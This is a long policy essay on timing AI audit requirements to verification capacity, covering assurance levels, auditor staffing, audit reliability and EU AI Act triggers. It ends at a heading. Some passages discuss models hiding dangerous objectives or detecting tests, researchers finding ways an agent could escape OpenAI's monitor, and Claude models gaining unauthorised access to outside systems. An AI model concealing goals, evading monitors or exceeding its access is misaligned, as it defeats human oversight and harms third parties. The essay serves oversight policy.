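# Safety Requirements That Tighten as Verification Capacity Grows: Designing a Schedule for AI Audits

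## What it means to tie a safety requirement to verification capacity

Some safety regulations start lenient and tighten in steps. The regulator times each step to the growth of the laboratories, auditors, test standards and supplies needed to comply and to check compliance. Governments have used such schedules for car exhaust, recycled plastic, biofuels and refrigerant gases. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a plausible next case. California, New York and Illinois already regulate the companies that train these models, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) recounts in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but few outside organisations can yet check what the companies do.

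A rule that takes effect before anyone can check compliance tends to become paperwork. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, warns that regulation that ignores capacity can lead to "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt the required committees and documents without changing their practice. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have done little to change how employers behave, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The Center blames the law's narrow scope rather than a lack of auditors, so the case shows only that an audit requirement can fail to change practice.

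A safety rule that takes effect only once verification is perfect may come too late to prevent harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recall in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a 1937 disaster with the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. They would like AI requirements to be in place before a comparable disaster.

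### The terms of a schedule

Stringency is how much a requirement demands of a company. A limit of 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour is more stringent for a power plant than a limit of 800. Verification capacity is how many times a requirement can be checked in a given period and how reliably those checks detect violations. Ten inspectors who each test twenty boilers a month and catch four out of every five faulty ones have a capacity of 200 checks a month at 80 percent reliability.

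Lead time is the interval between when a step is announced or triggered and when it applies. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, gives the example of a government that sets an efficiency requirement for refrigerators slightly beyond what is technically feasible and announces that it will apply only after a lead time of some years.

A ratcheting requirement rises in steps and can be lowered only by a formal decision. If bottles must contain 15 percent recycled plastic now and 25 percent in three years, a bad year for recycling does not by itself return the requirement to 15 percent. A phase-in introduces a new duty gradually, for instance by applying it to the largest companies two years before the small ones. A phase-down shrinks a permitted quantity, for instance by limiting importers' sales of a refrigerant gas to 60 percent of an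 earlier baseline and later to 30 percent. Whether either is also a ratchet depends on how easily someone can suspend the next step or undo the last one.

### Who does what, and what an audit is

The legislator creates the duty and usually leaves the detail to a regulator, the public agency that writes and enforces the working rules. The frontier developer, the company that trains the model, must comply. A third-party auditor, independent of the developer, checks the developer's claims, systems or compliance. An accreditor formally recognises that the auditor is competent and independent.

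California is filling these roles one at a time. Its frontier AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) records that the governor signed legislation in September 2026 on certifying independent verification organisations, as some US bills call third-party auditors. Under that law, SB 813, the state has until January 2028 to certify them, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Developers are therefore already subject to a safety law, while the state may not finish certifying its first auditors for another year. The checklist for governments in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) allows for such unevenness by listing separately whether a country's law requires outside assessment and whether its national accreditation body covers AI management systems.

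An evaluation measures something about a model or the organisation that runs it, such as how often the model helps with a cyberattack, while verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power a company reports for a training run. Brundage and colleagues include both in a frontier AI audit. Outside experts with deep and secure access to non-public information verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies audits only as verification. It does not count a duty to audit at a stated frequency as a provision on evaluation or verification unless the duty identifies what the audit examines.

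Proposals differ on what an audit should examine. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attaches each check to a defined service or decision process and limits each finding to that service or process. On this view, a model may need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an audit can be right about a flagship product and miss a riskier model in internal use. The choice affects how many auditors are needed. There are only a handful of frontier developers, though each would need a long and deep audit, while the many services built on their models might each need only a short one.

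Brundage and colleagues also argue that private auditors should do most of the auditing under public supervision, since governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts. Several of the authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably do some of the auditing. But financial auditing already relies on private firms under public supervision.

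### What a company must do, and how strongly it must prove it

A schedule of this kind can raise the duty itself, the strength of the proof that the company has met it, or both. Suppose a law requires a developer's model to refuse at least 90 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the regulator accepts the developer's signed statement as proof. The regulator could raise the figure to 99 percent and still accept the statement, which would make the duty much heavier without improving the proof. It could instead keep the figure at 90 percent and strengthen the proof by having an outside auditor test the model.

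The duty and the strength of proof required can change independently, but a heavier duty takes more testing to prove to the same standard. If a model refuses only 90 percent of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses n of them in a row is 0.9^n, which drops below 5 percent at n = 29. An auditor who sees 29 refusals in 29 attempts can therefore say, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that the model refuses more than 90 percent. A threshold of 99 percent requires 299 consecutive refusals, and 99.9 percent requires 2,995, so each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate multiplies the testing by about ten. This is the easy case, in which the test requests are independent and resemble the ones that matter, whereas real attackers search for requests that work.

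Money is one limit on how much checking anyone can do. The Next Web reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid fees for running a model) on a single investigation of OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI supplied the credits free. Reliability is the other limit, and more testing does not always raise it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a dangerous objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. For such a claim, the auditor's 2,995 clean attempts are weak evidence, and only some view of the model's internal workings could help.

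California's legislation shows how a safety duty can remain largely unchanged while the proof required becomes weaker. SB 1047, a predecessor to SB 53 that the governor vetoed, would have required a third party to determine whether a developer's model was safe. In Seth and Sankarapu's reading, SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but replaced the outside determination with disclosure and incident reports.

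The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement by six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, has a related defect (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that it calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to carry one out or what independence requires, so two developers could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The gap seems real, but the remedy calls for some caution because Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter definitions.

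A schedule needs two columns, one for each safety requirement and one for the proof that it has been met. Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for the second column. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit can give.

### Following capacity or forcing it

A regulator can follow capacity, tightening a requirement once the means of meeting and checking it exist, or force capacity, setting the requirement first to give somebody a reason to build those means. Environmental law has long used the second approach through technology-forcing standards, which demand more than companies can do when the standards are adopted. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) treats the idea as central to how American governments set limits on vehicle exhaust.

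The best case for making requirements follow verification capacity is that requiring more audits than competent auditors can do leads to missing or poor audits. If the law requires fifty audits and competent auditors can do ten, the other forty will either not take place or be poor. A poor audit can do more damage than a missing one because people rely on it; Desai describes customers who mistake a favorable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. It is also still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and a law that requires today's methods may be hard to change when better ones arrive.

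The argument for forcing is that capacity rarely grows by itself. Few people will train as AI auditors without clients, and a developer has little commercial reason to open its systems to them. Waiting for capacity also lets developers delay stricter requirements, because they control the access auditors need in order to improve. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required various industries to meet emission standards for which no technology existed, according to Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research group, and the catalytic converter followed. The prospect of regulation already has a milder effect in AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* finds that it influences what companies prioritize and what capacity they build.

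Forcing does not always work, however. American regulators tried it with airbags too, and nearly twenty years passed before airbags became compulsory. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists twelve conditions that make regulation more likely to lead to innovation. Three of them are that industry expects the rules to tighten over time, that higher authorities are unlikely to make the regulator relax them, and that the threat of enforcement is credible.

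Credible enforcement is the difficult condition to meet for AI. The Clean Air Act's 1970 car standards limited exhaust gases that laboratories could already measure, so the government only had to force carmakers to develop ways to comply. For frontier AI, the tools for checking compliance are also partly missing, and a regulator who cannot detect violations can make little credible threat to punish them. The Act is therefore weaker support for forcing AI audits than it first appears.

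Verification capacity has several parts, and a law can reach some of them directly. Developers control access to their models, records and staff, so a legislator can require them to provide it, along with funding. Training auditors takes longer, and auditors work for organisations that the developer's duty does not cover, so the law can influence them only through the fees developers pay. A reliable test for hidden objectives is an unsolved research problem, and no deadline guarantees a solution. A sensible schedule would probably require access and funding early, but for claims that nobody yet knows how to check, it would tighten requirements only as verification capacity grows.

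California's latest proposals lean towards forcing. In November 2026 the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law. If the legislature adopted them quickly, companies' duties and the proof required of them would both increase before the state had finished certifying any verifiers.

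### The dilemma between premature and late rules

The choice between following and forcing resembles a problem that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that delays may leave society exposed to serious harm. The same worry had already come up in California, where a State Assembly analysis set out critics' view that the evidence is too thin to justify regulation. The analysis answered them with a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

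Singer and colleagues think SB 53 can ease the dilemma. The law lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies power to verify what the companies claim. The disclosures should then inform better rules later. This arrangement is attractive if the verification happens. Seth and Sankarapu doubt that it can at present, because they think SB 53's claims presume more access than independent verifiers have. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

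Lack of evidence and lack of verification capacity are separate problems. A government may know which safeguard it wants but have nobody to check it, or have plenty of auditors but not know what they should check. A schedule that tightens as verification capacity grows directly addresses the shortage of auditors. It helps with the lack of evidence only indirectly, by letting the regulator learn from early, lenient audits before the later steps apply.

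Verification capacity also takes time to build, and there may not be much. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people expect AI to be able to train a more capable successor on its own as soon as summer 2027, before California's January 2028 deadline for certifying verifiers. They think it is too early to give up on policy, and such forecasts vary widely. But a schedule's designer cannot assume that capacity will have a decade to mature, as it did in some older industries.

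Designing the schedule starts with assessing what AI auditors can verify and how much of it, then deciding what should trigger each step and how fast the steps should come. The design then has to cover shortages, periodic review, the supply of auditors, and defences against companies or auditors who would gain from keeping the requirement low. That makes it possible to put numbers on a schedule for frontier AI and to ask where the older precedents stop applying.

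## Taking stock of what AI auditors can verify, and how much

A regulator who wants to tie requirements to verification capacity first has to measure the quantity and validity of audits separately. Quantity depends on the number of qualified auditors, the hours they can work, the access developers give them and the computing power they can use. Validity is whether an audit would catch a real problem. More funding fairly reliably increases quantity, but it improves validity only where a working method already exists.

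### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to show which errors an audit could still miss. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below, so AAL-2 includes everything available at AAL-1.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers a single AI system. Auditors query the model through an API, an interface for outside software, and compare several versions with safety filters on and off. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and see a few internal documents about the system and related decisions. With this access, they can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working exploit code, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. Auditors at this level accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They would miss undisclosed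 training runs, capabilities that only sophisticated prompting reveals, and any deliberate concealment.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), auditors examine the company's practices as well as one or more of its systems. They have gray-box access, meaning they can see part of how a model works and how the company made it, including samples of training logs and records of how the company divides its computing power. They interview staff in several departments and rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check whether it ran them as described. They also check the company's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. In the areas they sample, auditors can find negligence, cherry-picked results and departures from stated policy. They can still miss problems elsewhere, and a company that tried to hide a system from them could probably succeed.

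AAL-3, high assurance, covers everything the company does. Auditors have white-box access, a full view of every model, and authority to examine any process or decision. Automated systems monitor the models' behaviour and the company's use of computing power, and a certification lapses gradually when something important changes. Auditors can detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs, provided they can account for how the company's chips have been used. They could still miss a deception that compromised the monitoring or involved several colluding parties. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

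In defining AAL-4, very high assurance, Brundage and colleagues assume a company with ample resources that is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect facilities at short notice, hardware produces cryptographic evidence of what it has run, and engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering. These measures should reveal even fairly small hidden training runs, and only entirely new evasion techniques or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography should defeat them. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

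| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investment begins soon |
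| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if large investment begins soon |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, and the lower ones already look barely sufficient. METR used about $400,000 in API credits on one investigation of OpenAI's agents, enough to pay for an entire AAL-1 audit at the low end of the range. The last two dates need even more caution. In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, so the dates indicate what a determined research effort might achieve and would be unsuitable as statutory deadlines.

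For the near term they recommend lower levels, with AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They suggest this group could be defined as companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available.

### What auditors had reached by late 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access ordinary users have. Assessments were voluntary, examined a model at a single moment, and focused on what the model could do rather than on how the company managed risk. Their paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

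Auditors gained wider access to AI models early in 2026. For the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR was looking for risks from misaligned agents inside the companies, meaning AI systems that act on aims their developers did not intend. Brundage and colleagues had feared that audits would stop at public products. The pilot went beyond those, but its assessment window was only four weeks.

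In a document review from the same spring, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research. METR then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. So an outside reader can correct a company's reasoning without testing any models.

The deepest assessment came in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR also used this access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where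 it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This work lasted as long as an AAL-2 audit and had much of the same access. It fell short of AAL-2 in scope, because METR studied one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, although the AAL-2 access list includes records of that kind. Brundage and colleagues also expect AAL-2 auditors to be accredited, and California, for example, has until 2028 to set up accreditation. METR exceeded AAL-2 in one respect by taking no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models.

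One company therefore seems to have partly reached AAL-2, some months later than estimated, and other companies seem to have reached less of it. AAL-3 has not been reached, since an auditor with authority to examine anything would not have lost the computing check. The mixed result also shows a weakness in using the scale for legal purposes, because each level combines access, time, method and independence, and a real audit may be strong on some of these and weak on others. A regulator would do better to specify each component than to require "an AAL-2 audit", since companies could dispute whether a given audit qualified.

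### Embedded assessors and their right to publish

In October 2026 Anthropic moved from granting access for single projects to a standing arrangement. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

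OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

A case in November showed how much a right to redact can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the information might help other developers move faster, which is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one. The assessment began two months before the October announcement, so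 its terms may differ from those that apply now. Outsiders still have to take METR's word on the central question, and METR acknowledges that they must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Some critics doubt that this kind of arrangement amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the staff, the independence and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic answered part of the complaint by giving up the veto, but it can still withdraw its voluntary invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR has also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A law that guaranteed access would remove that worry and take little of auditors' time.

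### How many audits the workforce could do

Whether enough auditors exist for a given requirement is a matter of simple arithmetic once someone supplies the inputs:

Demand = developers × audits a year × person-months per audit

Supply = qualified staff × productive months × share free of conflicts

As an illustration, suppose a law covers eight developers and requires two audits of each per year, and each audit takes 24 person-months. Demand is 8 × 2 × 24 = 384 person-months a year. Suppose also that 60 people are qualified to do the audits, that each has nine productive months a year after leave, training and building new tests, and that 70 percent of them have no disqualifying conflict of interest. Supply is 60 × 9 × 0.7 = 378 person-months, enough for 15 of the 16 required audits and most of the last one.

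The same workforce could be more than sufficient or far too small under a different requirement. Each staff member contributes an average of 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 usable person-months, which gives the staffing needs below.

| Requirement for eight developers | Person-months a year | Qualified staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| One audit a year | 192 | 31 |
| Two audits a year | 384 | 61 |
| Continuous oversight by 12 people per developer | 1,152 | 183 |

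Annual audits, the frequency Illinois has chosen, would occupy about half of the assumed workforce. Continuous oversight by permanent inspection teams would need three times the people available. Moving from one to the other in a single step would multiply demand for specialists by six, and nobody can train them that quickly.

The amount of work an audit takes is the hardest input to estimate. METR's autumn work at Anthropic provides one real figure, two and a half people for eleven weeks, or a little over six person-months. If every audit were that size, sixteen would need only about 100 person-months and the shortage would disappear. But METR was answering a single question, while Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Four investigations of METR's size would take about 25 person-months,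 so the assumed 24 is plausible for a broad audit, though one example is weak evidence.

The share free of conflicts matters almost as much, and it depends on how strict the rules are. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably have to withdraw under the standards that bind accountants, which treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. During the autumn assessment, one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. If stricter rules cut the share from 70 to 50 percent, supply would fall to 270 person-months, enough for eleven audits instead of nearly sixteen. But a single percentage doesn't show which company each conflict involves. Someone with a former partner at Anthropic may still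 be able to audit Google, so assigning auditors carefully could recover some of the loss.

Counting organisations instead of people would overstate the supply of auditors. METR appears on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of assessors, and a staff member who spends October at one company is not available to the other. Audits also need computing. Sixteen investigations that each used $400,000 of API credits would need $6.4 million worth, and so far developers have supplied much of the computing for audits free. That keeps auditing cheap, but it makes audit capacity depend partly on the companies under audit.

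Other industries offer some guidance on how many of the auditors should be public employees. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight could handle black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and audits of governance and security, where other industries already have experienced auditors. The number of public staff should grow with the industry's risk, size and concentration. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union, that could mean hundreds of people, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

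This division differs from the mainly private system that Brundage and colleagues favour, and the difference grows with the assurance level. Under Stein and colleagues' approach, private evaluators could do most of an AAL-1 audit, but government staff would take part in much of the model testing at AAL-2 and above. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI currently give some of their deepest access to private organisations. A country that followed Stein and colleagues would need to count public evaluators separately, and probably recruit them, because even sixty private auditors could not do the work that the law reserved for the state.

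### Whether an audit would catch the problem

Staffing figures may overstate what AI auditors can verify, because even skilled auditors need methods that the field may largely lack. The clearest evidence comes from METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment portion of Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is improbable, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models were misaligned after all. A reader who found any one of these arguments strong enough could accept the overall conclusion, even if the others were weak.

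In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's risk claims on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they were confident in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

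That last doubt matters most for a schedule. If a check would return "low risk" whether the risk was low or high, its result would tell us almost nothing, and requiring it more often would not help. Suppose an audit has a 30 percent chance of catching a particular serious flaw. Two audits a year would have a 51 percent chance of catching it if their failures were independent, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If both used the same method and missed the same flaws, the second would add almost nothing but would still double the staff time.

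Anthropic's argument against hidden misalignment raises the same problem of shared blind spots. The company rates severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment as very unlikely, based on four arguments that it says each support a rating of "unlikely" at most. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would fail for different reasons. A model that can detect when it is being tested might defeat more than one of them, and Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

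Relying on limited capabilities is also difficult, because capabilities grow and because auditors must establish what a model cannot do. METR (2026) had trouble with the second in June. In a quick evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. To do so through testing alone, it would have needed more hard tasks than it had ready. METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The argument that METR found most persuasive in October therefore depends on a measurement that METR could not complete with its own tests in June.

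The October review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the company introduced employee-like access. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an auditor with only the published material would have judged it too favourably.

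More access may not be enough, though. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the current talk of verifying and auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about loss of control that somebody could confirm or refute. Nor are there settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. If Cotra is right, a law that requires audits of loss-of-control risk today would mostly produce expert opinion. Such opinion is still useful, especially from people with no stake in the answer, but a regulator should not treat it as proof of compliance.

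Cotra's doubts about validity apply more to some types of claim than to others. To check whether a company followed its own release procedure, an auditor can read the records and interview the people involved. The auditor can also test directly whether a safety filter blocks known attacks. A regulator could reasonably judge capacity adequate for these two questions but inadequate for detecting hidden objectives, even though the same sixty people would examine all three.

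### Measuring the reliability of audits

A regulator can check how reliable auditors are by having a second team repeat some of the audits without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds ten serious defects at a company, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team caught four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it catches about 40 percent of the serious defects present. Its eight findings would then imply about twenty defects in total. The teams found fourteen different ones, so roughly six remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method gives too low an estimate when both teams look in the same places, so the second team should use different techniques where it can.

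Repetition would also show how much an auditor's own choices affect the answer. In the autumn assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, that figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One competent team could honestly report a slight acceleration and another a near tripling of the rate. METR published the range, but a team that reported only one number would have hidden how much the result depended on its choices.

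Repeat audits take a lot of labor. If a second team repeated four of the sixteen audits in the illustrative example, demand would rise from 384 to 480 person-months, well beyond supply. The second team would also need the same confidential evidence as the first, because redacted reports do not contain enough information to check the conclusion. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

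Another test is to plant defects and see whether auditors find them. A developer could train a model with a known hidden objective, or remove an approval from a release record, without telling the audit team. If auditors found 12 of 20 planted defects, their measured detection rate would be 60 percent, though with so few trials the true rate could be from about 36 to 81 percent. With planted defects, the regulator knows the right answer, which is rarely true in real audits. But people can only plant problems they have thought of, so a team that catches every planted defect might still miss a model that developed a hidden objective by itself and became good at concealing it.

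The same idea works on a company's monitoring systems. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways an AI agent could escape the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several. OpenAI later reported that it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this when Bot Mutiny summarised the exercise. Outsiders learned more about the reliability of the monitoring from three weeks of work by two researchers than they would have from a list of the alerts it had raised.

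Incidents discovered later are a third kind of evidence, and a recent case at Anthropic shows their value and limits. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July, but the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material to share with METR. The search was an internal check rather than an outside audit, but preparing material for an outside reader helped expose its failure.

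The first search had caught three of the four incidents known at the time. Its true catch rate was at most 75%, because the total includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the wider search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. Finding all four is mildly reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still do so about one time in sixteen. Staff who know what earlier incidents looked like can also design a search that finds those and misses unfamiliar ones.

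Incident records also arrive late. The January incident came to light seven months after it happened. A regulator who waited for such records to learn that audits were unreliable might already have tightened the rules based on those audits. Planted defects and repeat audits can show whether audits are reliable before a step takes effect. These checks would use some of the auditing capacity they measure, so a realistic count of available auditors should set aside time for them from the start.

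## Choosing what raises the requirement: a date, a readiness test or both

A regulator who has counted the auditors and tested their reliability still needs a rule for using those measurements to set the day a legal duty begins. The simplest rule is a fixed date. A law might require annual outside audits from 1 January 2028, however many auditors there are by then. The legislature guesses once, in advance, when there will be enough audit capacity.

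A readiness trigger relies on a test instead of a guessed date. The stricter requirement takes effect a set time after somebody certifies that a stated condition holds, such as that ten accredited auditors exist or that a standards body has published a test method. It never takes effect if nobody certifies the condition.

A third design keeps the trigger but adds a backstop date, on which the step applies whether or not the condition holds:

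Application date = the earlier of the backstop date and (trigger date + lead time)

The step can come early if readiness does, but it cannot come later than the backstop. The lead time is meant to let companies work with the finished standards before the duty starts. If the lead time is six months and certification comes less than six months before the backstop, the duty still starts on the backstop date, so companies get less than the full six months. Each further day of delay in certification shortens their preparation by a day.

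### The trigger that the European Union considered

The European Union came close to adopting the third design for AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems used for purposes such as hiring, education and biometric identification, and others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Providers must meet requirements on data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The Act covers general-purpose models under separate rules that already apply, so the high-risk rules are a precedent for how to time a requirement rather than for frontier audits.

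The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for standalone systems and a year later for embedded ones. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing them. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) cited delays in harmonised standards, the technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it meets the law. Member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules and the conformity assessment bodies that would check some of the systems.

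The Commission's draft tied the start of the duties to its own decision that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Standalone systems would have to comply six months after that decision and embedded systems twelve months after it. The duties would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded systems, even if the Commission never made the decision. The table applies this rule to several possible decision dates.

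| Commission confirms readiness | Standalone systems must comply | Embedded systems must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

If the decision had come on 1 December 2026, providers of standalone systems would have had the full six months' notice. If it had come on 1 September 2027, six months would have run to 1 March 2028, so the December 2027 backstop would have applied first, leaving about three months' notice. Providers would have known the backstop date all along, but they would have had only half as long to work with the finished standards. A decision after 2 June 2027 could no longer have changed when the requirements applied to standalone systems.

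The draft left a lot to the Commission's judgment, since it did not define "adequate" or set a deadline for the decision. The supporting measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications (substitute technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) and Commission guidelines. The Commission would therefore have been certifying some of its own work, and could have delayed the duties by finishing that work late.

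The condition also focused on whether companies could comply. The Commission cited the slow appointment of authorities as a reason for postponement, but its examples of supporting measures included neither enforcement staff nor conformity assessment bodies. It could arguably have declared the system ready while the organisations meant to check compliance were still missing. That matters less for most standalone systems, because only biometric ones currently fall within the scope of conformity assessment bodies. It would be a serious flaw in a frontier AI audit requirement, because the purpose of the trigger would be to establish that auditors can do the work.

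### Why the legislators kept only the dates

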